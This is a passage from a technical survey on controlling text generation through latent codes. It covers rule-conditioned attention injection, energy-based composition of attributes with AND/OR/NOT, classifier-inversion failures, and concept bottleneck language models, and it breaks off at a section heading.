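The mathematical dataset has seven rules and about 28,000 examples. The syllogistic and explanatory datasets have about 5,000 examples each, the first covering 24 valid patterns and the second eight kinds of inference. The explanatory rules come from Zhang's annotations, which define most of them as operations on graphs of sentence meaning. Argument substitution replaces one part of a premise's graph with a part from the other premise. In the example, "a scar on the knee" replaces "a scar".

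A rule in logic applies to any premises of the right form. Zhang and colleagues define a rule more weakly, as an input–output pattern, and state that they do not study whether models can combine or generalize rules.

### Learning a code from labeled inferences

The model has two BERT encoders, a code of 32 numbers, and a decoder based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. For each training problem, the procedure is:

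1. A keyword search retrieves 12 similar problems that use the same rule.
2. The first encoder reads the rule label, premises and conclusion of each retrieved problem. The average of the 12 resulting vectors is the code z.
3. The decoder learns to write the conclusion of the original problem using z.
4. The second encoder reads the rule label and premises of the original problem, without the conclusion. A linear classifier learns to recover the rule from its output.
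5. A divergence penalty draws the two encoders' distributions together.

The second encoder acts as a learned prior. It can supply a code at generation time, when there is no conclusion to read. Written as a quantity to minimize, the training objective is

loss = −log p(rule, premises, conclusion | z) + β · max(λ, KL) + w · classification loss.

Repeatedly annealing β and setting a free-bits minimum λ help prevent posterior collapse. The weight w controls how strongly training favors codes from which the classifier can predict the rule.

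### Injecting the code into attention

The decoder has to receive the code somehow, and Zhang and colleagues compare three ways of inserting it into attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions in a text. Each position has a query, a key and a value. The model compares a position's query with the keys of the available positions, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

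attention = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V.

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key.

| Injection method | Formula |
|---|---|
| Add the code to keys and values | softmax(Q(K + z)ᵀ/√d) · (V + z) |
| Add the code as an extra position | softmax(Q[z; K]ᵀ/√d) · [z; V] |
| Add the code to queries | softmax((Q + z)Kᵀ/√d) · V |

The formulas suggest why the choice matters. Suppose a query gives two earlier words scores of 2 and 1, so that their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Adding z to every key raises both scores by the same amount, which leaves the weights unchanged. Adding z to every value then simply adds z to the output. As written, the first method therefore can't redirect attention within a layer. (Qwen also rotates queries and keys according to their position, so the cancellation is exact only if the software adds z after that step.)

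Adding z to the query changes each word's score according to how well z matches that word's key. If the scores change by −1 and +1, the weights become 0.27 and 0.73. A code for substitution could in principle direct the decoder toward the term to copy. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that a query containing information about the rule retrieves the stored values more effectively.

The table gives accuracy for the first three tasks and BLEU for explanatory inference. "New variables" means that the test expressions use different variables from the training data.

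| Injection | Rule supervision | Math | Math, new variables | Syllogisms | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No code | None | 38.0% | 1.9% | 70.0% | 65.7 |
| Keys and values | No learned prior | 52.9% | 2.0% | 34.0% | 61.3 |
| Keys and values | w = 0.5 | 28.1% | 1.9% | 9.0% | 26.2 |
| Keys and values | w = 1.0 | 21.3% | 1.6% | 0% | 20.5 |
| Extra position | No learned prior | 41.9% | 2.0% | 33.0% | 63.1 |
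| Extra position | w = 0.5 | 48.6% | 1.9% | 85.0% | 59.9 |
| Extra position | w = 1.0 | 23.0% | 1.9% | 0% | 60.2 |
| Queries | No learned prior | 38.9% | 2.0% | 92.0% | 64.5 |
| Queries | w = 0.5 | 66.4% | 1.9% | 86.0% | 62.2 |
| Queries | w = 1.0 | 50.6% | 2.1% | 33.0% | 61.2 |

Adding the code to the queries gave the best result of the three methods on every task. It raised math accuracy from 38.0% to 66.4% and syllogism accuracy from 70.0% to 92.0%. The model without a code also saw the name of the rule in its input, so these gains don't come just from telling the model which rule to use. But on explanatory inference, no version with a code did as well as the model without one.

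Some of the improvement in math depends on the retrieved examples. Without a learned prior, replacing similar training examples with random ones reduced accuracy from 38.9% to 30.2% for query injection and from 52.9% to 6.1% for key and value injection. As a useful control, Zhang and colleagues gave the plain model the same examples in its prompt, but it kept writing further examples after its answer and they did not filter these out. Its accuracy of about 6% is therefore weak evidence of whether the examples helped.

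Zhang also tested separate codes for syntax and meaning, injecting syntax into the queries and meaning into the keys and values. The two codes provided complementary information on mathematical derivations.

### The neural tangent kernel argument

Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why rules might occupy separate parts of the encoder's parameters. Let f be the model's output, treated here as a single number, and ∇f(a) its gradient with respect to the parameters for example a. The neural tangent kernel compares two examples:

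Θ(a, b) = ∇f(a) · ∇f(b).

A small training step on a changes the output for b roughly in proportion to this number. Suppose a toy model has two parameters, and its gradient is (3, 0) for a differentiation problem and (0, 2) for an integration problem. The dot product is 0, so a training step on one problem doesn't change the output for the other. If the gradients were (3, 1) and (1, 2), the dot product would be 5, and training on one problem would affect the output for the other.

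The argument has four steps:

1. The rule label is part of the input, so the gradient depends on it.
2. Different rules require different transformations, so their gradients tend to point in different directions.
3. If the data for each rule are distinct enough and the network has enough capacity, the product of gradients from different rules is close to zero.
4. Training on one rule then barely affects the others, so each rule gets its own subspace of the parameters, and sentence vectors for different rules form separate clusters.

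The theory describes networks of infinite width, and Zhang acknowledges that this may make it unreliable for real networks. Steps 2 and 3 also come close to assuming the conclusion. For example, differentiation and integration both require the model to parse an expression and copy symbols, so their gradients probably overlap. Step 4 needs a further argument, since separate gradients do not guarantee separate clusters of sentence vectors.

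The measurements fit the argument when supervision is strong. With w = 1.0, gradients from different rules had cosine similarities mostly near zero in the encoder's last layer, and the sentence vectors formed visible clusters. With w = 0.1, many similarities were higher and the clusters disappeared. Zhang and colleagues show this in heatmaps and two-dimensional plots but do not give a numerical measure of how well the clusters separate.

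### Recognizing a rule or applying it

Clusters like these are weak evidence that the model applies the rules, because the encoder receives the rule's name as input and the classifier trains it to preserve that name. An encoder that copied the name and used nothing from the premises would still produce perfect clusters.

The best evidence comes from the problems with new variables. A model that had learned the general rule should still solve them, because changing the letters in an expression doesn't change how to differentiate it. But all nine versions with a code scored between 1.6% and 2.1%, about the same as the plain model. The 66.4% on familiar variables therefore shows that the code helps the decoder reproduce learned patterns, but not that it carries a general procedure.

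Better separation did not improve the conclusions either. For all three injection methods, accuracy on math and syllogisms was lower with w = 1.0 than with w = 0.5. The best syllogism score came from a version without the learned prior or the classifier attached to it. The plain Qwen model became less accurate when trained on more than 2,000 examples per rule, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a sign that it retrieves memorized examples instead of reasoning with rules.

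A more direct test is to keep the premises the same and change the rule. Zhang did this with T5, an ordinary encoder–decoder model, by putting the name of the inference type before the premises. The premises were that blacktop is made of asphalt concrete and that asphalt has a smooth surface.

| Requested inference | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Property inheritance | "blacktop has a smooth surface" |
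| Conjunction | "asphalt and blacktop have the same surface" |
| Generalization | "a blacktop is a kind of asphalt" |
| Argument substitution | "the blacktop is made of smooth surface" |

The form of the conclusion changes with the request, but the last two conclusions don't follow from the premises. Across the test set, GPT-4o judged that 67% of conclusions were consistent with their premises and 63% matched the requested type. Zhang reports the two figures separately, so the share that met both conditions could be as low as 30%. Some pairs of premises may have no valid conclusion of the requested type. Zhang cautions that language models may be unreliable judges of logic.

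This control used a written label, not a sentence vector. The label also helped the model write the expected conclusion, raising the large T5's BLEU score from 57 to 67. Adding the type and its description to a prompt raised GPT-4's score from 47 to 52. But when the medium-sized T5 had to pass all its information through one sentence vector, its score fell from 61 to 42, even with the label. For explanatory inference, developers should therefore try naming the rule in the input before training a vector to represent it.

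A program can also apply the rule directly to the latent code. In an experiment with T5VQVAE, Zhang replaced the latent vectors for a term in one premise with those for a term in the other and decoded the result. From "a shark is a kind of fish" and "a fish is a kind of aquatic animal", this produced "a shark is a kind of aquatic animal". Because the program performs the substitution, the model doesn't need to have learned it. But the evidence is two printed examples, and someone still has to identify which terms to exchange.

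Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule codes mainly capture memorized patterns. They suggest that diffusion language models, which can revise many tokens at once, may make it easier to impose constraints and combine rules. They also retrained the whole decoder, so it remains unclear how to add such a code to a large model whose weights stay fixed. A useful first test would be to replace only z with the code for another rule, keep the premises and written label the same, and use an algebra program to check whether the conclusion changes correctly for unfamiliar variables.

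## Finding a code value that meets several conditions

The edits in the previous section change one feature of a sentence at a time, but a user may want a review that is positive, in the past tense and about food. With a continuous code z, the software has to find a value that satisfies all three conditions and that the decoder can still turn into fluent text. *Controllable and Compositional Generation with Latent-Space Energy-Based Models* (Nie, Vahdat and Anandkumar, 2021) presented a method for generating images that meet several conditions at once. *Composable Text Controls in Latent Space with ODEs* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2022) adapted it to text as LatentOps.

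### Turning conditions into energies

An energy function assigns a number E(z) to every code, and the probability of a code is proportional to exp(−E(z)), so codes with low energy are likely. For a request with attributes a₁ to aₙ, LatentOps uses

E(z) = ½‖z‖² + λ₁E₁(z) + … + λₙEₙ(z), where Eᵢ(z) = −log p(aᵢ | z).

The term ½‖z‖² is the energy of the VAE's standard Gaussian prior, and it grows as the code moves away from zero. A small classifier computes p(aᵢ | z) from the code instead of the text. Each weight λᵢ sets the importance of its attribute.

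Suppose the classifiers give one code probabilities of 0.9 for "positive", 0.8 for "past tense" and 0.5 for "about food". With all weights at 1, the three energies are 0.105, 0.223 and 0.693. Their sum is 1.022, which equals −log 0.36, where 0.36 is the product of the three probabilities. A code with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.1 has a higher total energy of 2.32, so near-certainty about two attributes does not make up for a low probability of the third.

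Liu and colleagues can add a new attribute without retraining the VAE. They encode labeled sentences and train a classifier on the resulting codes, with as few as 200 sentences per class. The labels can also come from separate datasets. Their restaurant reviews had no formality labels, so they trained the formality classifier on different text.

### Why the search needs a prior

Suppose the code z is one-dimensional and the probability that a text is positive is σ(4z), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). This probability is 50% at z = 0 and 98% at z = 1. The classifier's energy is log(1 + e⁻⁴ᶻ), which keeps falling as z increases, so an optimizer that uses only the classifier pushes z toward infinity. Raising z past 2 barely lowers the energy, because the probability is already 99.97% there, but a decoder trained on codes from a standard Gaussian has had almost no training examples with z above 4.

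Adding the prior's energy gives

E(z) = z²/2 + log(1 + e⁻⁴ᶻ).

The slope, z − 4(1 − σ(4z)), is zero at about z = 0.49. The classifier gives this code an 88% chance of being positive, and the code is an ordinary value for the decoder.

The minimum is only the most probable code. Codes drawn from the whole distribution have a mean of 0.73 and a standard deviation of 0.68, so sampling gives more varied text than always using the minimum.

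### Combining conditions with AND, OR and NOT

Energies can also express logical combinations of attributes. The last column of the table assumes that the classifiers assign a probability of 0.9 to attribute a and 0.2 to attribute b. Every combination includes the prior's energy.

| Condition | Energy from the classifiers | Factor applied to the prior | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| a AND b | E_a + E_b | p_a · p_b | 0.18 |
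| a OR b | −log(exp(−E_a) + exp(−E_b)) | p_a + p_b | 1.1 |
| a AND NOT b | E_a − αE_b | p_a / p_b^α | 4.5 with α = 1 |

AND becomes a sum of energies because multiplying probabilities adds their negative logarithms. This assumes that the attributes are independent given the code. The sum has a minimum even when no code satisfies both conditions. *Energy Generative Modeling* (2026) demonstrates this with two energies in the plane whose low points lie in different places. Samples drawn from their sum fell on a ring between the two sets of low points. Because the search returns a code even for an impossible request, a developer should check each classifier's probability at that code.

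The formula for OR is called a log-sum-exp. When the two energies differ a lot, its value is close to the lower one, so a code only needs to satisfy one condition. The formula counts codes with both attributes twice, which is why the example exceeds 1. If the attributes are independent, the exact value is 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.92.

OR is sensitive to the relative scale of the energies. In the same experiment, more of the OR samples fell in one set because the two trained energies were slightly misaligned, by 0.023 on a scale of about 62. Nie and colleagues add a tunable constant to one attribute's term to balance the two. They set it to ln 20, which multiplies that attribute's weight by 20.

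NOT is less well behaved because it subtracts an energy. As b becomes less likely, E_b grows toward infinity, so the search can keep lowering the total without limit. Du, Li and Mordatch (2020) point out in *Compositional Visual Generation and Inference with Energy Based Models* that a negated concept alone doesn't define a probability distribution. In their image model it produced chaotic textures, so they always combined it with a concept that should be present.

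A Gaussian prior gives the energy a minimum, but that minimum can still be at an extreme code value. In the one-dimensional example, the condition "not positive" has the energy z²/2 − α log(1 + e⁻⁴ᶻ). With α = 1, the minimum is at z = −4, four standard deviations from the prior's center. With α = 0.35, it is at z = −1.4.

There are several ways to limit the effect:

- *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (2022) divides by the probability of the unwanted concept, as in the table, and leaves the weight for the user to tune.
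- *Energy Generative Modeling* uses a weight of 0.35. In its test, 4,973 of 5,000 samples landed near the wanted centers and none near the unwanted ones.
- Nie and colleagues reduce α as E_b grows, so that the subtracted term never exceeds 0.1.

If the classifier outputs proper probabilities, a developer can avoid subtraction by using −log(1 − p_b) as the energy of "not b". In the example, the minimum is then at −0.49, the mirror image of the minimum for "positive".

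### Langevin sampling

Langevin dynamics draws codes from the distribution by combining downhill steps with random noise:

new z = z − (η/2) · ∇E(z) + noise with variance η.

Here ∇E is the slope of the energy and η sets the step size. Suppose the search for a positive text starts at z = −1 with η = 0.1. The slope is −4.93, so the downhill step moves z by 0.25 to −0.75. The software then adds a random number with a standard deviation of 0.32 and repeats the procedure from the new position. Without this noise, z would settle at 0.49 instead of continuing to move. Over a long run with small steps, the noisy search visits each region in proportion to its probability under the distribution.

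The method is hard to tune because large steps make it inaccurate and small steps make it slow. Developers often reduce the noise to get results sooner, which makes sampling more like plain optimization. Nie and colleagues used 100 steps with η = 0.01 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, although the formula requires 0.1. They acknowledge that choosing η and the noise level separately biases the sampler.

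Liu and colleagues found that Langevin sampling produced fluent but repetitive text, with outputs such as "awesome food is great as always!" and "great food is awesome as always!"

### Sampling with an ODE

Nie and colleagues preferred a method based on diffusion. A diffusion process gradually adds noise to real codes until they follow a standard Gaussian. An ordinary differential equation (ODE) can reverse this process without adding any randomness along the way. For a code with attributes a, it is

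dz = −½β(t) · [z + ∇log p(z) + ∇log p(a | z)] dt,

where time t runs backward from T to 0 and β(t) sets the speed. For a standard Gaussian prior, ∇log p(z) = −z, so the first two terms cancel. This leaves

dz = ½β(t) · ∇(E₁ + … + Eₙ) dt.

Because dt is negative, the code moves downhill on the classifiers' energies. LatentOps then works as follows:

1. Pick a starting code.
2. Run the classifiers on the code and compute the slope of their weighted total energy.
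3. Move the code a short distance downhill. A standard ODE solver chooses the distance automatically.
4. Repeat until t reaches 0, then decode the result.

To generate new text, Liu and colleagues start from the output of a small generative adversarial network (GAN) trained to imitate the encoder's codes. They found that random draws from the Gaussian prior didn't always decode to coherent text, because the encoder's codes don't exactly follow the prior. To edit an existing sentence, they start from that sentence's own code.

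The table compares samplers in LatentOps for controlling sentiment, tense and formality at once. Accuracy is the geometric mean over the three attributes. Self-BLEU measures how much the outputs resemble one another, so a lower score means more diverse outputs.

| Sampler | Accuracy | Perplexity | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langevin | 57.3% | 2.3 | 96.8 |
| Reverse diffusion with noise | 67.5% | 62.5 | 6.7 |
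| ODE | 93.7% | 25.8 | 21.1 |

The ODE works best here, but it doesn't sample correctly from the stated energy. With the speed schedule of Nie and colleagues, which raises β from 0.1 to 20, the starting values −1, 0 and 1 in the one-dimensional example end at 1.07, 1.09 and 1.22. About two thirds of draws from a standard Gaussian lie between −1 and 1, so about two thirds of the results fall between 1.07 and 1.22, compared with about 6% in the correct distribution.

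The error comes from assuming that one classifier is valid at every noise level. Early in the reversal, the code is nearly pure noise and carries almost no information about the attributes of the final code, so the correct slope is close to zero. But the method applies the classifier's full slope from the start. Nie and colleagues also describe their sampler as a gradient flow that refines a random code, which is a better description. The prior affects the result only through the starting point.

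### Results of the energy methods on text

Liu and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large a code of 64 numbers by training only its word embeddings and a few added layers. They compared LatentOps with two methods that apply classifiers while the model generates text word by word. PPLM uses a classifier's gradients to change the language model's internal state, and FUDGE reweights each candidate word by the estimated chance that the finished text will have the desired attribute. The last row shows results for a model fine-tuned on labeled data for each combination of attributes.

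| Method | Accuracy on three attributes | Perplexity | Time for 150 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 59.8% | 17.5 | 3,182 s |
| FUDGE | 55.6% | 11.5 | 36.1 s |
| LatentOps | 93.7% | 25.8 | 5.5 s |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 91.9% | 10.3 | not reported |

LatentOps was fast because it searched over 64 numbers instead of words. Its text had a higher perplexity, meaning it was less predictable to the scoring model, than text from the other methods, but human-written sentences from the same domain had a similar perplexity of 24.5. The experiments covered only single sentences.

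Successive edits were less reliable. After Liu and colleagues made formal reviews informal, 85% of the results counted as informal. That share fell to 75% after they also made the reviews negative, and to 61% after they changed the tense as well. For each edit, the method also decodes 20 slightly different codes and keeps the best result. In a test of sentiment editing, accuracy was 75% with two candidates and 95% with 20, so some of the method's success comes from choosing among candidates.

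When sentiment labels come from film reviews and topic labels from news, the two sets of codes can lie far apart, leaving few codes between them that decode well. *MacLaSa* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a penalty on the distance between the centers of the two sets, and a classification loss that keeps different attributes distinguishable.

A text counted as correct only if it matched both the requested sentiment (one of two) and the requested topic (one of four). MacLaSa succeeded 59.2% of the time and LatentOps 44.4%, with similar perplexities of 28.2 and 26.1. Without the distance penalty, MacLaSa's score fell to 51.2%. Because the attributes shape MacLaSa's VAE, adding a new attribute means retraining the VAE, which LatentOps avoids.

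A separate test of samplers used the same trained VAE throughout:

| Way of choosing the code | Both attributes correct |
|---|---|
| Random code from the GAN | 13.2% |
| Langevin | 26.9% |
| ODE, starting from the Gaussian prior | 37.8% |
| ODE, starting from the GAN | 58.2% |

A realistic starting point therefore mattered a great deal. This makes sense because the ODE has no term that returns an unusual code to the region the decoder was trained on.

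In *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space*, Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022) instead tried to describe where the real codes lie. They argue that an attribute's codes often form an irregular region, so the average of two codes can fall outside it and a search that follows a slope can get stuck. They trained a normalizing flow, an invertible network, to map each attribute's codes to a Gaussian with its own center. The software picks a point in this simpler space and maps it back to a code for the decoder.

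To combine attributes, it can average their centers or use an ODE to find a point about equally likely under each attribute. The average score for sentiment, topic and avoiding toxic language was 89.9% with averaged centers and 92.2% with the ODE, compared with 81.6% for LatentOps. Each attribute was scored separately, so these figures are not comparable with MacLaSa's stricter joint score.

Gu and colleagues also varied the random noise around a single attribute's center. When they requested positive text, 99.9% of the outputs were positive without noise, compared with 78.7% with the full amount. Perplexity fell from 85.0 to 34.3, but the diversity score also fell, from 64.9 to 49.9.

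Later work also steers latent codes with small classifiers. In *Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (2026), a diffusion model produces a latent plan before the language model generates text, and a classifier guides the diffusion. For negative sentiment and toxicity reduction, this balanced control and fluency better than DExperts, which uses fine-tuned specialized language models to guide each word.

### What happens with classifiers alone

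In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) tested a search that uses only the classifiers. Their generator passes the text through a concept bottleneck, in which each attribute has its own part of the code and its own classifier. The encoder produces 32 numbers per attribute, and a trained component called the injector uses them to adjust every layer of a language model.

The main dataset, Fyelp, contains restaurant reviews labeled with sentiment, the writer's gender, cuisine and tense. Cuisine has five possible values and the other attributes have two each, which makes 40 combinations. Guessing at random gives an average accuracy across the four attributes of (50 + 50 + 20 + 50)/4 = 42.5%.

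To find a code, Bing and Shao minimized the sum of the classifiers' energies, a procedure they call classifier inversion. They started from the classifier's own weights for each requested label and took 50 optimization steps. The classifiers reported success, but a separate set of classifiers that read the generated text found accuracies close to chance, even for combinations seen in training:

| Model | Classifiers alone, seen combinations |
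|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 43.0% |
| GPT-2 Medium, 355 million | 46.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 41.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 45.3% |

One output began "class class class Class Class Class Kids". Claude Opus 4.7 rated none of 20 texts from the smallest model as fluent. Nine were strings of repeated or unrelated words, and the other 11 were mostly grammatical text on other subjects, such as city news. Training measures looked healthy throughout, so a developer watching only those and the classifiers on the code would have missed the failure.

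More optimization did not help. On the smallest model, Bing and Shao tried three learning rates with 50, 200 and 1,000 steps, and no setting scored above 47%. The result also held for a second dataset, Amazon product reviews, where the requested topic appeared 20.2% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance.

### Measuring how far the code has drifted

The cause was an off-distribution code, meaning one unlike the codes the generator was trained on. Bing and Shao encoded 4,000 training reviews and computed the mean and standard deviation of each number in the code. They then measured each chosen code's Mahalanobis distance, which is its distance from the mean in units of the standard deviation. The code of a real review scored about 1.0 on their scale, while codes produced by classifier inversion scored 3.3 with GPT-2 and 3.7 with Llama. A comparison with the ten nearest training codes showed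 a similar gap.

These codes made the injector change the language model far more than it had in training. In Llama, the change was 3.3 times the size of the model's own internal signal at the first layer and 85 times at the last. On average, the change was 40 times as strong as with the code of a real review. In the small GPT-2, it was only 2.7 times as strong, yet accuracy was still at chance. Bing and Shao don't fully explain this difference between the models.

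If distance causes the failure, penalizing it should help. They added a term that grows as the code moves away from the average training code:

loss = classifier energy + β · average of ((z − mean)/standard deviation)².

With the best β, accuracy on seen combinations rose from 43.0% to 57.5% for GPT-2 and from 41.5% to 52.9% for Llama. GPT-2's perplexity fell from about 130 to about 20. To check that the gain didn't come only from pulling every code toward the center, Bing and Shao also tried a penalty that applies only beyond two standard deviations. This raised accuracy by about 9 points on both models, which is good evidence that codes leaving the training distribution were an important cause of the collapse.

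### Predicting the code from the labels

A much simpler method worked better. After training the generator, Bing and Shao fitted a small network, which they call a label-conditioned prior, that takes the requested labels and predicts the average code of training reviews with those labels. Fitting it takes less than a minute, and generation needs no search. The predicted codes had Mahalanobis distances of 0.5 to 0.6. They were closer to the center than the codes of individual reviews because averaging cancels out the peculiarities of each review.

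The table gives accuracy on combinations seen in training.

| Way of choosing the code | GPT-2, 124 million | Llama 3.2, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers alone | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| Classifiers and distance from the overall average | 57.5% | 52.9% |
| Classifiers and distance from each label's average | 60.7% | 52.7% |
| Random draw from a learned distribution for the labels | 57.2% | 70.0% |
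| Label-to-code predictor | 67.7% | 81.7% |

The third row comes from a smaller sample of 312 reviews, but the differences from the predictor are large enough that this doesn't matter much. The fourth row uses a normalizing flow, like that of Gu and colleagues, to model the full range of codes for each combination.

The predictor can also supply codes for combinations absent from its training data. On one held-out combination, it reached 55.2% with the small GPT-2, 61.5% with GPT-2 Medium, 64.2% with Qwen and 76.1% with Llama. Always using the average code of the most similar known combination gave 46.6% for the small GPT-2 and 66.9% for Llama, so the predictor does more than look up known codes.

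A single held-out combination can be misleading. On this one, classifier inversion with Llama appeared to reach 64%, although its text was incoherent. The evaluating classifiers tended to label such text as negative, male and present tense, and the held-out combination happened to have all three of these labels. Bing and Shao therefore repeated the test with half of the 40 combinations held out:

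| Model | Classifiers alone | Label-to-code predictor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | 48.5% | 55.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 50.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 52.8% | 60.5% |

The advantage is smaller on two of the models but in the same direction. Accuracy also varies widely between attributes, which these averages don't show. On the single held-out combination, Llama with the predictor got sentiment right 98.1% of the time, cuisine 64.9% and gender 67.6%.

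Bing and Shao think the predictor works well because it removes noise. In GPT-2 Medium, codes for the same combination of labels varied with a standard deviation of 0.43 per dimension, while the averages for different combinations varied by only 0.33. Bing and Shao tested this on the small GPT-2 by averaging the codes of several real reviews with the requested labels. Accuracy rose from 61.5% with one review to 68.1% with 256, about the same as the predictor's.

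Noise reduction is probably only part of the explanation. Averaging 64 reviews should already remove seven eighths of the noise, but it raised accuracy to only 63.7%. Most of the gain came between 64 and 256 reviews, and the same jump appeared when half of the combinations were held out. The score for 256 comes from a single random selection of reviews.

Meta-CTRL, the strongest published system, controlled several attributes better than the predictor. With GPT-2 Medium, it scored 68.7% on the held-out combination, compared with 61.5% for the predictor. PPLM and FUDGE, which use classifiers to guide the words, scored 42.5% and 41.7%, so that approach also failed on this benchmark.

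### What this means for energies with a prior

Bing and Shao did not test LatentOps or MacLaSa, so their result does not show that those methods fail in the same way. Their generator isn't a VAE, nothing in its training pulls the codes toward a standard Gaussian, and their basic search has no prior. LatentOps and MacLaSa train a VAE that does pull codes toward a standard Gaussian, and they start from realistic codes. Both produced readable text with the requested attributes far more often than chance.

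The search that penalizes distance from the overall average is the closest equivalent to an energy with a prior, since the penalty is the energy of a Gaussian fitted to the training codes. The penalty prevented the complete collapse, but the search still scored 10 points below the predictor for GPT-2 and 29 points below it for Llama. A search may therefore need a prior of this kind and still not find a good code.

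It is also unclear how strong the penalty should be. With 32 numbers per attribute, a β of 16 would give it the same weight as a true Gaussian prior. Bing and Shao tried values up to 3, and accuracy peaked at 0.1 for GPT-2 and 0.3 for Llama. A β of 16, though correct in theory, might hold the code so close to the center that the requested attributes become too weak.

Their finding is more directly relevant to the ODE sampler, because the sampler's steps follow only the classifiers. A developer can include the prior in the energy and still run a search that doesn't use it. LatentOps and MacLaSa rely on a good starting point and a limited running time to keep the code near those seen in training. MacLaSa's score drops from 58.2% to 37.8% without the GAN, which suggests that this protection is fragile.

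A developer who has a fixed set of attributes and texts labeled for all of them should try the label-to-code predictor first. Energies are more useful when the labels come from separate datasets, when users want to add attributes later, or when a request includes OR or NOT. Optimization can also improve on simple averages if it uses a good description of the real codes. In the work of Gu and colleagues, it raised the score from 89.9% to 92.2%. With any search, the developer should compare the chosen code's distance from the training codes with the distance for codes of real texts, and check the generated text with a classifier that the search did not use.

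## Named concept units inside large language models

A named concept unit is a single number inside the network that stands for one concept, such as "sports". A user who wants an article about sports can raise that number directly. The systems in the previous section represented each attribute with many numbers, so software had to search for a suitable code or predict one. Developers can build named concept units into a model during training or look for them in an existing model.

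### A bottleneck added by fine-tuning

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) adds named units to Llama 3 8B. In an ordinary language model, a final linear layer turns the last hidden vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Sun and colleagues place two layers side by side before this step, one with a unit for each concept and one with unnamed units, because a few concepts can't determine which word comes next. The final layer takes both layers' outputs as input, so each concept unit has a fixed weight for every token.

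This bypass creates a problem much like posterior collapse, since the final layer can rely on the unnamed units alone. Sun and colleagues address it with adversarial training. They train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the unnamed units, while training those units to make the classifier's predictions uniform.

The concept labels are the categories from four standard datasets. To steer the model, Sun and colleagues set the requested unit to 100 and the other named units to 0. They then generated 100 tokens without a prompt and had a separate classifier identify the text's category. The perplexity columns compare the model's text with that of an ordinary fine-tuned Llama.

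| Dataset | Categories | Success, no adversarial training | Success, full method | Perplexity, full method | Perplexity, ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, film reviews | 2 | 57% | 82% | 116.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 69% | 95% | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| AG News | 4 | 52% | 85% | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| DBpedia, encyclopedia entries | 14 | 21% | 76% | 37.6 | 41.5 |

Adversarial training clearly helps. Sun and colleagues describe control without it as close to random. That is fair for the film reviews but not for AG News, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. They also consider the differences in perplexity too small to matter, because incoherent text scores around 500, but perplexity nearly doubled on the Yelp reviews.

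The experiments provide little evidence about combining concepts. The training loss treats the categories as mutually exclusive, so a story about the business of sport has to be labeled either business or sport. Sun and colleagues also developed an efficient way to label more concepts. ChatGPT proposes the concepts, and a sentence-embedding model scores how well each one fits a text. They used this method for classifiers with 208 to 476 concepts, but the generators in the table had at most 14.

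### Steerling's concept library

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built concepts into a model from the start of pretraining. Their model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model that fills in a block of 64 masked positions over several steps before moving on to the next block.

No existing list of concepts was large enough, so they made one:

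1. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each, and a language model wrote tags for every chunk.
2. Software grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones.
3. A language model named the remaining clusters and merged near-duplicates. With short lists for tone and a few other attributes, this gave 33,732 labels.
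4. A smaller network learned to assign the labels and annotated the whole training corpus.

In a blind test on 34 concepts, people rated how well each name fitted a list of characteristic words. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. The labels on individual chunks are noisier. A language model rated their relevance at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 2 means that the concept is at least minimally present. The library has about 33,600 labels for content but only about 80 for tone.

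A label applies to a whole chunk, so training needs a way to connect it to individual tokens. If kₜ is the activation of a concept at token t, between 0 and 1, the model's probability that the chunk contains the concept is

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂) … (1 − kₙ).

Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens combine to give 0.64. One strong activation anywhere in the chunk satisfies the training objective, so a low value at a particular token doesn't show that the concept is absent from the chunk.

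### What bypasses the named concepts

Steerling replaces the last hidden vector with a sum of three parts:

hidden vector = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual.

Each concept contributes its activation times a learned vector. The model learns the unnamed concepts without labels, and there are about three times as many of them as named ones, for a total of roughly 135,000 concepts. The residual holds whatever neither group captures. Because the final layer is linear, every logit splits exactly into contributions from the named concepts, the unnamed concepts, and the residual.

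Suppose the logit of "latte" is 4.0, with 2.7 from the named concept "coffee", 0.8 from unnamed concepts and 0.5 from the residual. Setting "coffee" to zero at this layer lowers the logit to 1.3. The probability of "latte" relative to words the edit doesn't affect then falls to e⁻²·⁷, or about 7%, of its former value.

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts, named and unnamed together, account for 87.6% of the size of the logits. In the example, the figure would be 87.5%, and it would stay the same if the named concept supplied 0.8 and the unnamed ones 2.7. A developer therefore can't use it to determine how much of the output a rule over named concepts could affect. Removing the residual would raise the figure to 100%, but they kept the residual because the model performed clearly worse without it.

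Several training methods keep the named part meaningful. One penalizes the model when its unnamed concepts duplicate the named ones. Early in training, the final layer also receives the true labels instead of the model's predictions, which limits concept leakage, where a unit carries information that its name doesn't cover. When Madsen and colleagues trained the model to follow instructions, the measured overlap between the named and unnamed parts rose again, from 1.55 to 2.86.

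### Raising and suppressing a concept

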